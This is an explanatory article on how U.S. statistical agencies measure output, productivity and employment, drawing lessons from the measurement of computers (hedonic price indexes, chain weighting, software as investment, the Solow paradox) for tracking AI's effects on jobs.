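# Measuring AI's effects on jobs: lessons for official statistics from the computer revolution

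## How governments measure output, technology use and jobs

Government agencies use published methods to produce official statistics, such as the unemployment rate and gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the goods and services a country produces. Legislators, central banks and businesses rely on these figures, as do economists who study how new technologies affect output and work. When computers spread in the second half of the twentieth century, agencies measured their use late and irregularly, with surveys and accounts built for other purposes, and some of the resulting figures misled people about productivity and jobs. Since the public launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same agencies have faced a similar task with artificial intelligence (AI).

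Many countries give most of this work to one national office, such as Statistics Canada or Statistics Denmark. The United States divides it among several agencies, three of which matter most here.

### The agencies

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Department of Labor, publishes the monthly unemployment rate and job count, the Consumer Price Index and the productivity figures. The Census Bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, counts the population every ten years, profiles the country's businesses every five years, and runs many surveys in between. It runs some of these surveys for other agencies. For example, its interviewers collect the survey answers that BLS uses to calculate the unemployment rate.

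The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), also in the Commerce Department, compiles the national accounts, the tables from which it calculates GDP, investment and real output. *BEA's Economic Accounts, Part 3* (2026) traces the accounts to the Great Depression, when policymakers had no comprehensive measure of economic activity and Simon Kuznets, working for the government, estimated national income for 1929 to 1932.

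The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) collects little of its own data. Most of it comes from other agencies, which often gathered it for other purposes, such as collecting taxes or paying Social Security benefits (*BEA in Brief*, 2020). The most complete data come from the Economic Census, which takes place every five years. Between censuses, BEA updates its estimates using faster but less complete indicators, then revises them. A claim about GDP growth therefore needs to include the date of the estimate used. Economists call a series as it stood on a given day a data vintage. A new product can also go years without being listed separately in the accounts. In August 2026, BEA was still exploring a separate account for AI production.

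### Who answers

Household surveys ask people about themselves and their work. The main American one is the Current Population Survey (CPS). Each month its interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households and ask what each member did during one particular week. *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains how the answers determine who is unemployed, since interviewers never ask that directly. Anyone who did any paid work that week counts as employed. People without a job count as unemployed if they looked for one in the previous four weeks and could have started, or if they expect to be recalled from a temporary layoff. Nearly everyone else is outside the labor force. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the employed and unemployed together. Households take part for four months, leave the survey for eight and return for four,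 so about three-quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next.

The CPS covers the self-employed and records age, schooling and occupation. Its weakness is that workers often do not know why their employer hired or fired people.

A business survey goes to firms or workplaces. In the Current Employment Statistics program, or payroll survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks worksites how many people they employ. The sample covers about 30 percent of all employment, and the first estimate appears about three weeks after the period it describes, according to the BLS *Monthly Employment Situation Report*. The survey counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two jobs is counted twice, and it leaves out farm workers, household staff and the self-employed. It also sorts jobs by what the employer produces, so hospital employment doesn't change if a hospital cuts ten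 billing clerks and hires ten nurses.

Household surveys collect occupations but little about the employer, while business surveys generally collect information about the employer but little about occupations. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics noted this in *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its summary of a meeting of academic, industry and government experts.

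Administrative records are data that an agency collects to run a program. The most useful ones for measuring employment are the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. The law requires nearly all employers to file, so the reports come close to a full count, and BLS uses them once a year to correct its payroll survey. The Census Bureau also uses unemployment insurance records to create linked employer-employee data, which connect each worker to an employer and follow both over time. The reports arrive with a delay and do not give the reason a job disappeared or, in most states, the worker's occupation. Administrative records also leave out anyone the program does not cover. BLS does not count the unemployed from benefit rolls because many jobless people have used up their benefits, do not qualify or never apply.

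The table lists the American sources that recur in later sections. It draws on the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) and on Goldschlag's review in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

| Source | Agency | Who answers | How often | Records occupation | Asked about AI by mid-2026 |
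|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | BLS and Census | People in about 60,000 households | Monthly | Yes | No |
| Current Employment Statistics (payroll survey) | BLS | Worksites | Monthly | No | No |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | BLS | Employers, on hires and departures | Monthly | No | No |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | BLS | Employers | Yearly, pooling three years of answers | Yes | No |
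| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Census | Panels of about 200,000 firms | Every two weeks | No | Yes |
| Annual Business Survey | Census | 300,000 to 850,000 firms | Yearly | No | In some years |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | BLS | Nearly all employers, through insurance filings | Quarterly | No | No |

### Output per hour

Labor productivity is the ratio that economists reach for first when they ask whether a technology is paying off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines it as

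labor productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

Real output measures quantities, but quantities of different things, such as haircuts and tractors, can't be added together directly. Statisticians instead divide spending in dollars by a price deflator, an index of how much prices have risen. For small changes, productivity growth is roughly the growth of dollar output, minus the rise in prices, minus the growth of hours worked. If dollar output grows by 6 percent, prices by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent, measured productivity grows by about 2 percent. But if part of the price rise reflected better goods, and true inflation was 2 percent, productivity grew by about 3 percent and the published figure is a third too low.

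The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) takes the output figure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which relies on BLS for many of its price data. The hours come mainly from the payroll survey. Since that survey measures hours paid, BLS uses two other surveys to adjust them, one to remove paid leave and one to account for salaried staff's unpaid extra work. The headline productivity figures leave out government and nonprofits. BEA estimates their output largely from what they pay their staff, a method that builds in little or no productivity growth.

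A second measure, multifactor productivity, also takes account of capital:

multifactor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

The shares are the portions of total cost that go to capital and to labor. If a firm buys computers and output per hour rises by exactly the amount expected from the extra equipment, labor productivity rises but multifactor productivity does not.

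### A clerk and her invoices

Three terms for a technology's effect on work are easy to confuse. The work of an invoice clerk at a furniture wholesaler can illustrate them. She matches each bill to an order, types the amounts into the accounts, and phones suppliers when the numbers differ.

Software that reads documents could do the matching and the typing, so her job has high AI exposure. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with, whether or not anyone uses it. Her score would be the same if the wholesaler still kept its books on paper. Researchers usually derive these scores from lists of tasks, often from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes occupations.

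An AI adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who report using AI. Workers and firms can give different answers, even about the same office. If a clerk at a wholesaler pastes invoices into a chatbot on her own initiative, she would report using AI in a survey of workers, but her manager, answering for the firm, might report that it doesn't. If the wholesaler buys accounting software that contains a machine-learning model, the manager may know about the model when the clerk doesn't.

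A worker is displaced when she loses her job because her employer no longer needs her to do the work. Suppose the tool halves the time each invoice takes. The wholesaler might give the clerk twice as many invoices or move her to supplier disputes, in which case she has adopted AI in an exposed job without being displaced. It might lay her off, which is displacement. Or it might keep her until she retires and not replace her, so that the job disappears without a layoff and the person harmed is a younger one who never finds an opening. The clerk could also be displaced at a company that has never used AI, if a rival with better software takes its customers. The Congressional Research Service notes more generally that an employer's need for workers depends partly on what its customers, suppliers and competitors adopt.

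### Sampling error and other errors

Sampling error is the chance difference between an estimate and the true figure that arises because a survey interviews a sample and not everyone. Statisticians gauge it with the standard error. About nine times in ten, an estimate lies within 1.6 standard errors of the figure a full count would give. For total unemployment in the CPS, that margin is about 300,000 people, or just under 0.2 percent of a labor force of roughly 170 million.

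The problem is much worse for small groups. The survey reaches about 110,000 of some 275 million people aged 16 and over, so each respondent represents about 2,500 people. If 10,000 clerks lost their jobs to AI, the sample would include about four of them. Goldschlag considers the CPS unfit for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25, who feature prominently in the debate about AI and jobs.

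Larger samples reduce sampling error, but halving it takes four times as many interviews. They don't reduce errors from wording, coverage or nonresponse. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the AI question in its two-weekly business survey. It had asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asked about "any of its business functions". The measured share of firms using AI rose from 10 to 17 percent. With 20,000 to 30,000 firms answering, sampling error would account for about half a percentage point. A jump caused by a change in method is called a series break. Willison (2026) reported in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since October 19, 2026 the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", to comply with an executive order. This change may cause another series break.

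Coverage error arises when the list from which statisticians draw a sample leaves out part of the population. A freelance bookkeeper who loses all her clients does not affect the payroll survey, because she was never in it. Private data have the same weakness. The customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, are not a cross-section of American business. Ramp put the share of businesses paying for AI at 48 percent in February 2026, when the Census Bureau put the share using it at 18 percent.

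Nonresponse biases a survey's results when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Only about 10 to 15 percent of firms answer the two-weekly survey. If firms that are keen on technology are also more likely to respond, the survey will overstate the adoption rate, and the published margin of error would not reflect that bias. Occasionally, no interviews take place. Haver Analytics noted in *U.S. Employment and the Unemployment Rate Rose in November* (2025) that there are no household data for October 2025, when the federal government was shut down.

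### Dates from the computer era

- **1951:** The Census Bureau took delivery of Univac I, one of the first commercially made computers, and used it to tabulate part of the 1950 census.
- **October 1984:** Census interviewers made the first national count of computer users, through a supplement to the CPS, meaning extra questions that ride on a regular survey for one or a few rounds.
- **December 1985:** BEA introduced a price index for computers that allowed for their rising quality.
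- **1987:** The economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.
- **1995:** BEA announced chain weights, which entered the published GDP figures in January 1996. The method measures each year's growth with the prices of neighboring years and links the results, where BEA had previously valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year.
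- **1999:** BEA began to count business spending on software as investment. It had treated most of it as a running cost, like electricity.

The Census Bureau first counted computer users nationally 33 years after it got its own first computer. It has moved faster with AI, adding questions about AI-related technologies to its annual business survey in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. Since 2023, it has also asked firms about AI every two weeks.

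### Late 2026

The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Census data that Kent Applied charted in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Unemployment fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0 percent in November 2026, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while payrolls shrank by 6,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall in unemployment to people leaving the labor force, which lost about 178,000 people. BLS also revised its earlier figures for September and October down by 78,000 jobs.

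None of this looks like mass displacement, but it is unclear what the early stages would look like. Suppose the wholesaler lays off its clerk. If she looks for work, the CPS will count her as unemployed, provided her address is in the sample. If she gives up looking or goes back to college, she leaves the labor force and barely affects the unemployment rate. The payroll survey will show one fewer job in wholesale trade, unless the firm has since hired a driver. Months later, the insurance filings will show that she no longer works there, but not why, and probably not what her occupation was.

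The Congressional Research Service argues that measuring AI's effect on employment requires data on who adopts AI, how it changes what workers do, and how many people work in each occupation. These data now come from different surveys, with different respondents and delays. Business use of AI is rising while unemployment stays near 4 percent. It is unclear whether statisticians using these surveys would detect displacement if it began, or how long that would take.

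## How the national accounts measured computers

The national accounts matter to the debate about jobs, although they do not show who lost a job or why. Economists look to productivity for signs that machines are doing more of the work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) takes the output data for its productivity figures from the accounts. Real output depends on price indexes, and for more than two decades the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assumed in its published accounts that computer prices never changed.

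### From dollars to quantities

Suppose businesses spend $100 million on computers in each of two years, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 20 percent. To find out how much computing they bought, a statistician sets the price index at 1.00 in the first year and 0.80 in the second, then divides spending by the index:

first year: $100 million ÷ 1.00 = $100 million

second year: $100 million ÷ 0.80 = $125 million

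Real purchases rose by 25 percent although spending didn't change. If the index stays at 1.00, the second division gives $100 million again and the accounts record no growth. The error compounds. After ten years of such price falls, $100 million buys more than nine times as much computing as it did at the start, and with a constant index the accounts record none of the increase.

BEA used a constant price index for computers until December 1985. Wasshausen and Moulton explain in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* that the agency had no acceptable index. BLS, its usual supplier of prices, had none either. In *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, Gordon (1990) complained that the BLS Producer Price Index left out computers while covering hundreds of less important kinds of machinery. BLS began publishing computer prices in 1991.

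Dividing sales by the number of machines sold would not have solved the problem, because the machines were improving. By Gordon's figures, the average mainframe cost $420,000 in 1955 and $968,000 in 1984, so an index of average prices would have more than doubled. Gordon's index, which holds performance constant, fell by a factor of more than 1,300 between 1951 and 1984.

### Pricing a product that keeps changing

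Statisticians usually hold quality constant by following the price of an identical item from one period to the next, which they call the matched-model method. It works well for goods such as strawberries, but a new model of computer has no earlier price to match. Suppose a manufacturer sells machine A for $10,000 in both years, and in the second year introduces machine B at the same price and twice the speed. Comparing A's price in the two years shows no change, though computing on B costs half as much.

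The method would still give the right answer if competition from B forced the price of A down to $5,000. Gordon gives two reasons why the data might not show this drop. Manufacturers might discount old machines but report the list price to statisticians, or they might keep the old price and let sales of those machines dwindle.

A hedonic price index gets around this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how several characteristics each affect a price. A. T. Court coined the name in the 1930s while studying cars, on the reasoning that a price measure should allow for the extra happiness that better cars brought. For computers, a simple version is

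ln(price) = a + b₁ × ln(speed) + b₂ × ln(memory) + d(year) + error

Each observation is one model in one year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how much more a machine costs when it is faster or has more memory. The term d(year) is zero in the first year and has its own value in each later year. It measures how far prices have moved since the first year for machines of the same speed and memory. The price index is 100 × e^d(year). If d is −0.223 in the second year, the index falls from 100 to 80, which is the 20 percent fall in the example above.

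BEA developed its first hedonic indexes with IBM, then the dominant computer maker. The indexes covered processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. When a machine did not exist in the base year, the researchers used the hedonic regression to estimate what it would have cost that year. According to *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021), the 1985 indexes went back only to 1969, and BEA still held the price constant for earlier years. BEA added personal computers in 1987 and extended the series back to 1959 in 1991.

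The delay over personal computers mattered because the market was changing quickly. Gordon calculated that mainframes fell from 97 percent of the value of American computer purchases in 1969 to 46 percent in 1984. BEA's new deflator left out the smaller machines that had taken their place.

Statisticians can also combine the two methods, matching models where possible and using the regression only when a model is replaced. Wasshausen and Moulton give a hypothetical example of how BLS does this. A $1,000 laptop is replaced by a $1,200 model that differs only in having a processor 100 megahertz faster. If the regression shows that each megahertz adds $3.50 to the price, the extra speed is worth $350. Subtracting that from $1,200 gives a comparable price of $850, so the quality-adjusted price falls 15 percent even though the actual price rises 20 percent.

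Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, list estimates of how fast computer prices fell, ranging from 14 to 40 percent a year. Much of the range reflects different machines and periods, since personal computers in the late 1990s got cheaper faster than earlier mainframes. But two studies of mainframes between 1972 and 1984 also disagreed. One found that prices fell 14 percent a year, and the other found 19 percent. Over those twelve years, the amount of computing a dollar bought would have grown about sixfold at the lower rate and more than twelvefold at the higher rate.

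### Were the price falls too good to be true?

The economist Edward Denison objected in 1989 that the falls in computer prices were suspect because nobody had seen any like them before. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, replied that researchers had since found similar falls in the prices of French computers, medical scanners and early automobiles, and even faster falls in semiconductor prices. The computer figures had looked unique because official statistics had missed the other cases.

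Denison also argued that hedonic indexes did not belong in national accounts because they measured what buyers would pay for better machines, while the accounts should measure what it cost to make the machines better. Triplett answered that a hedonic index can be interpreted as measuring either one, and that nobody had shown that the two differed for computers.

Computer users made the more intuitive complaint that someone who types letters on a machine ten times as powerful as the last one does not type ten times as many letters. In a 1997 paper that attracted attention in countries considering the American method, McCarthy wrote that users would probably never realize much of the theoretical gain, partly because bloated software absorbed it. Triplett replied that the firm had bought the capacity, however it then used it. This is a good defense of the price index, which is meant to measure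 what firms bought, but it leaves open whether the purchases made anyone more productive.

McCarthy also argued that an index based only on hardware would exaggerate the fall in the price of the whole package, because computers came with software installed and software was getting cheaper more slowly than hardware. Triplett agreed that this would be true if statisticians built the index by averaging separate price indexes for speed, memory and software. But they started with the price of the whole package and adjusted it only for better hardware, not better software.

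A hypothetical example shows why this reverses the error. Suppose an old computer and its replacement both cost $1,000, but the new one has hardware improvements worth $250 and software improvements worth $50. Adjusting for both means comparing $1,000 with $1,300, a price fall of 23 percent. If only hardware is counted, the comparison is with $1,250 and the fall is 20 percent, so leaving out software makes the measured fall too small. Triplett added that if software tended to improve along with speed or memory, omitting it could distort the regression coefficients, and the resulting error could go in either direction.

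Triplett had been BEA's chief economist when he drafted these replies, and Landefeld and Grimm also worked there, so the agency's defenders were hardly neutral. Their best evidence came from outside BEA. Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms had built a matched-model index for personal computers, using quarterly prices and sales and no explicit quality adjustment. Landefeld and Grimm compared it with hedonic indexes for the same machines, from late 1994 to late 1998:

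| Average yearly price fall | Matched-model | Hedonic |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers | 30.6% | 31.0% |
| Notebook computers | 24.6% | 26.3% |

BEA's index for personal computers fell by 32.5 percent a year. The methods agreed because the researchers had data frequent enough to show the prices of older machines dropping as each new generation of processor arrived. The two methods had given different results for earlier mainframes, for which the data were sparser. The comparison therefore supports BEA's figures for the 1990s better than its figures for the 1970s.

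Landefeld and Grimm also estimated how much quality adjustment could have added to GDP growth. Between 1995 and 1999, the average price of a personal computer fell by 7.7 percent a year without adjusting for quality, while BEA's quality-adjusted index fell by 33.3 percent a year. Because computers were a small part of GDP, the difference added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Wasshausen and Moulton estimated that the effect was less than a tenth of a percentage point for 2001 to 2005.

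### Weights that went out of date

The new price index created a problem when BEA added computers to the rest of output. BEA valued each year's quantities at the prices of a single base year, which does little harm if relative prices are steady. But the accounts now showed computers getting cheaper every year, so base-year prices gave them far too much weight in the years after the base year.

A hypothetical economy has only two products, computing and everything else. A unit of computing cost $10 in the base year and costs $2.50 now. A unit of everything else has cost $1 throughout.

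| | Quantity last year | Quantity this year | Base-year price | Current price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 | 14 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Everything else | 900 | 918 | $1 | $1 |

At base-year prices, output rises from $1,000 to $1,058, or 5.8 percent. At current prices, it rises from $925 to $953, or 3.0 percent. The quantities are identical, but the first calculation uses a computing price four times the current one.

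Gordon noted that because BEA used 1982 as its base year, when computers were already cheap, it understated their contribution to investment before 1982 and overstated it afterwards.

The chain weights that BEA adopted in the mid-1990s largely removed this bias. For each pair of consecutive years, BEA now calculates growth twice, once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, so no price is more than a year out of date. It takes the geometric mean of the two results, then multiplies the yearly figures together to form a series. Landefeld and Grimm report that the change lowered average measured growth between early 1991 and mid-1995 by 0.5 percentage point a year. Falling computer prices accounted for about three-fifths of that reduction.

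Most other countries still used fixed weights in 2000, which complicated international comparisons. Trade also complicated them. If a country imports all its computers, a falling computer price index raises its real investment and real imports by the same amount. Real GDP barely changes, because GDP excludes imports.

### Software becomes an investment

Until October 1999, BEA counted computers as investment but most software as a running cost. The distinction affects GDP, which includes investment but excludes whatever firms use up in making other products. Suppose an insurer buys a $1 million program to process claims. If the program is counted as a running cost, the software company's output rises by $1 million, but the insurer's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount, so GDP is unchanged. If it is counted as investment, GDP rises by $1 million.

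Landefeld and Grimm estimate that software investment contributed 0.31 percentage point a year to real growth between 1995 and 1999, nearly as much as the 0.37 point from computers.

Once BEA counted software as investment, it needed a price for it. For some packaged software, such as spreadsheets and word processors, it could estimate a hedonic index. Programs that a company writes for its own use have no market price, so BEA valued them at cost and built their price index from programmers' wages and the cost of their supplies. Suppose better tools let a team write two programs a year instead of one. If pay stays the same, spending and the price index also stay the same, so recorded output does not rise even though the team writes twice as many programs.

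BEA has tried to fix this for more than twenty years. In 2003 it gave the price of packaged software a 25 percent weight in the index for custom and in-house software. It then examined data on more than 8,000 software projects, including a standard measure of how much each program could do. Early results suggested that prices were falling by 10 to 25 percent a year, while the official index was rising by about 1 percent. But Strassner and Wasshausen explain that the estimates were too volatile for BEA to rely on. In 2018 it settled for a modest adjustment for programmers' rising productivity, which changed the average price trend for 1997 to 2017 from a rise of 1.0 percent a year to a fall of 0.1 percent.

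### Services measured by their staff

For some service industries, statisticians had no good measure of output and used the amount of labor as a substitute. If employment in an industry rose by 3 percent, they assumed that its output had also risen by 3 percent. Measured labor productivity in these industries therefore could not grow.

A hypothetical bank has 100 clerks who process a million checks a year. It buys computers, and the same clerks process two million. A statistician who infers output from hours worked records no change in output. If the bank instead lays off 20 clerks and still processes a million checks, the statistician records a 20 percent fall in output. Measured labor productivity stays the same in both cases. Multifactor productivity, which also accounts for capital, would appear to fall because the bank has more equipment but no extra recorded output.

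Figures for other industries also relied on cost indexes, like those for in-house software, so they could show almost no growth in multifactor productivity. In 2000, estimates for about 20 percent of GDP were still based on costs or inputs, according to Landefeld and Grimm. BEA had recently replaced its input-based estimate for banking with a BLS index of banking services, which raised real GDP growth by an average of 0.05 percentage point a year.

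These methods made the effects of computers especially hard to measure. The economist Zvi Griliches found that more than 70 percent of private computer investment was in trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services, which he called the "unmeasurable sectors." Any benefits from computers were probably in the industries where the accounts were least able to measure them.

But better measurement would not necessarily have revealed large gains. In Triplett's example, a transaction at an automated teller machine cost about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers made about twice as many, so banks saved little. The benefit was mostly convenience, which did not appear in banks' output because they typically did not charge for it. Yet a bank that pushed customers too hard toward the machines lost many of them. Triplett concluded that errors in measuring services probably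 hid some of the gains from computers, but he doubted that the errors were large enough to explain the era's weak productivity growth.

### AI in the accounts

The American national accounts do not list AI separately, so BEA researchers estimated its effects indirectly from industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). Their main model suggested that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs. The results were less robust when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

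The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest edition of the international guidelines, makes AI a distinct type of software. The IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* describes the new category as an "of which" item, which shows how much of software investment is AI. AI software already belongs in the software total, so listing it separately would not raise GDP. Some participants in a UN Statistics Division consultation doubted that countries could find the data to report software, AI and data separately.

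The guidelines value purchased AI at its market price and AI that a company develops for itself at cost. The second rule raises the same problem as in-house software. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, and a year later spends $1 billion training a much better one. If wages and other input costs haven't changed, a cost-based price index makes the two investments look equal.

*Counting AI*, an article from the Brookings think tank, argues that the accounts also treat much investment in AI as a running cost. Its examples include preparing data, writing prompt libraries, testing systems and reorganizing work around them. Productivity could look worse at first, while firms bear these costs, and better later, when the benefits arrive. The argument is stronger for reorganization than for the models, because in-house software has counted as investment since 1999, while the accounts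 have no comparable entry for reorganizing work, such as redesigning a claims department.

**Free and bundled services.** In spring 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for a standard subscription. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) uses these figures to show how little of households' use involves a recorded sale. When a business uses a free chatbot, the accounts may capture the result, such as higher sales, without showing that AI contributed.

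AI features added to existing products cause a different problem. If an office software package gains an AI assistant and still costs $30 a month, buyers get more for their money, so the price index should fall, as it should have when computers got faster. According to the Brookings article, current software price indexes are often too coarse or too slow to capture such improvements.

A company in one country may use a model developed in a second and running on servers in a third. This makes it hard to say where the investment took place and which country's output should include the service. Coyle and Poquiz recommend more detailed trade statistics and tables that trace purchases between industries across borders. As with computers in the 1990s, a country that imports its AI equipment could record a surge in real investment but hardly any direct effect on GDP.

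To adjust prices for quality, a hedonic index needs characteristics that statisticians can measure and buyers care about. Speed and memory worked well for computers, but it is less clear what would work for a chatbot. The Brookings article suggests scores on standard tests of AI models, along with user ratings and data on how people use the products. But once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, its score can barely rise, however much the model improves. Wasshausen and Moulton warned that hedonic regressions in general can't adjust for characteristics they leave out. If AI models became much better at working unsupervised, for example, an index based on tests of knowledge would not capture that improvement.

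Governments often measure the output of schools, welfare offices and police forces by what these services cost to run. Coyle and Poquiz warn that this could hide much of the value of AI in public services. If a welfare office uses AI to handle the same claims with fewer staff, its costs fall, and so may its recorded output. They point to a similar effect in the private sector, where a chatbot that resolves a medical or legal question can replace a paid appointment, lowering GDP even though the patient or client is no worse off.

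### Asking firms what they spend on AI

Better accounts would require data on how much firms spend on AI. Coyle and Poquiz note that existing surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, but not the type or value of the services it buys. Purchases of AI are often grouped with other software.

To reduce the burden on respondents, the Census Bureau proposed in 2025 to drop an item on software investment from its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which covers companies' revenue, costs and investment. In a letter included in *60-Day Notice Comments Received*, BEA's chief economist asked the Census Bureau to keep the items it intended to cut. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed adding a question on total spending on AI products and services, including subscriptions and systems developed in-house. It acknowledged that firms might struggle to answer as AI becomes part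 of ordinary software.

Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) summarizes a more recent proposal, published in a September notice, to add three AI questions to the regular questionnaire of the Bureau's two-weekly business survey. The questions cover the use of generative AI and its effects on the total number of employees and on new employees. None covers spending, though the Bureau is considering other AI topics for future rounds.

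The Brookings article proposes measuring AI use without surveying firms. AI companies already count the tokens, or small chunks of text, that their models process. They could report totals by industry and region, converted to a common unit. This would be quick and would measure how heavily firms use AI, but counting tokens, like counting computers, misses differences in quality. A thousand tokens from a better model may be worth far more than a thousand from an older one.

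Some firms can evidently estimate their spending on AI. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional bank of the US central bank, found that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. It estimated that private employers would spend roughly $280 billion in total in 2026. BEA would still need a price index for AI to turn such figures into quantities. If spending rises by 50 percent while the price of a given capability falls by 20 percent, real purchases rise by about 88 percent. If the price index missed that decline and stayed constant, the accounts would show a rise of only 50 percent.

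## What the productivity and factory figures led people to believe

When Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, American productivity had been growing slowly for fourteen years. Triplett gives the official growth rates as they stood in 1998:

| Growth per year | 1948–73 | After 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 2.9% | 1.1% |
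| Multifactor productivity | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Output per hour doubles in about 24 years if it grows 2.9 percent a year, but takes 63 years at 1.1 percent. Productivity growth also slowed in most other industrial countries.

Solow's remark could support opposite beliefs about jobs. If computers were barely raising output per hour, they could not have been replacing workers on a large scale. But if the statistics were missing the gains, they might also have failed to show many workers being replaced.

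Productivity growth slowed after 1973, years before most offices had a computer, so computers can't have caused the slowdown. Zvi Griliches called it a problem, "but not a computer problem." The cause of the slowdown is a separate question from why heavy spending on computers didn't speed growth up again, and some explanations answer only one of them.

### A small part of the capital stock

Growth accounting divides output growth among its sources. It rearranges the formula for multifactor productivity and, in this case, separates computers from other capital:

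output growth = (computers' share × growth of computer capital) + (other capital's share × its growth) + (labor's share × growth of hours) + multifactor productivity growth

The last term is whatever growth the inputs leave unexplained. In a hypothetical economy, computers earn 1 percent of income, other capital 29 percent and labor 70 percent. Computer capital grows by 20 percent a year, other capital by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent. If output grows by 2.5 percent, the sum is

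2.5 = 0.20 + 0.87 + 0.70 + 0.73

Computers contribute only 0.2 percentage point, even though the stock of them doubles in less than four years.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel did this calculation for the American economy in 1994 and also got about 0.2 point a year. The contribution stayed small when they counted all information-processing equipment, and when they counted computers together with software and the labor of the people using them. By 1997, businesses were spending about 14 percent of their equipment budgets on computers, but computers made up only about 2 percent of the capital stock, partly because firms replaced them so quickly.

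Studies of individual firms seemed to point the other way. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen 2011) describes work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt on several hundred large firms between 1987 and 1991. Each extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year, or roughly 50 cents after depreciation. That is a very high return, although firms that bought many computers may also have been better managed. Oliner and Sichel had tested their own result by assuming unusually high returns, and computers' contribution to growth rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 point. Computers could therefore be very profitable for the firms that bought them and still add little to national growth.

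Kevin Stiroh studied industries separately and found that those using computers intensively had substituted cheap computers for other inputs, including labor. Labor productivity rose in those industries, but multifactor productivity did not. Computers could therefore replace workers in some industries while barely affecting the national figures.

The small share of computers explains why they did not lift growth much in the 1980s, but not why growth had already fallen.

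### Did the errors grow?

Statisticians measured output badly in the service industries that bought most of the computers. This could have hidden some of the benefits, but a constant error cannot explain a slowdown. If the statistics had understated productivity growth by half a percentage point every year, true growth would have been 3.4 percent before 1973 and 1.6 percent afterwards, which is still a fall of 1.8 points.

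Measurement error can explain the fall only if the error grew or the badly measured industries became a larger part of the economy. Triplett found little evidence that the error had grown. The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists who examined the Consumer Price Index in the 1990s, estimated that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year, with consumer services accounting for about 0.4 point. That is a large error, but the estimate was for then-recent years, so it does not show that the error was smaller before 1973.

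The growing share of services in output also explains little of the slowdown. Suppose statisticians understate the growth rate of services by one percentage point a year, and services expand from 40 to 50 percent of output. The error in total growth rises from 0.4 to 0.5 point, which accounts for only a tenth of a point of the slowdown. Triplett added that the error should have grown gradually, whereas productivity slowed abruptly.

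Stiroh's figures show a related puzzle in the industries that used computers most, where multifactor productivity growth fell as computer use rose. Poor measurement is a plausible explanation in finance, where economists disagree about what a bank's output is. But the same pattern appeared in stone, clay and glass manufacturing, where output is much easier to count.

Some of the benefits may also have ended up in other countries. Triplett describes a toy company that once manufactured in the United States. Computers and cheap telecommunications let it design toys at its American head office, contract the manufacturing to Asian factories, ship directly to retailers and handle its finances offshore. Profits rise, but much of the productivity gain may appear in the figures for Asian factories and Caribbean banks. Only the head office remains in the United States, and its output is very hard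 to measure. Its American factory workers have lost their jobs partly because of computers, although no computer does their old work.

Another explanation on Triplett's list is that people were impressed by the number of new products when they should have looked at the percentage growth in the range of products. An economy with 1,000 products needs 100 new ones to expand its range by 10 percent, while an economy with 10,000 needs 1,000. Innovation can therefore look faster every year without the growth rate rising.

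### The comparison with electric power

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David suggested that the gains from computers were delayed. By his account, electric power had no effect on productivity growth in American manufacturing until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Even then, only slightly more than half of factory machinery ran on electricity. An owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor still had to drive every machine from the same shafts and belts. Small motors on individual machines allowed a better layout, but owners had to reorganize their factories to get it.

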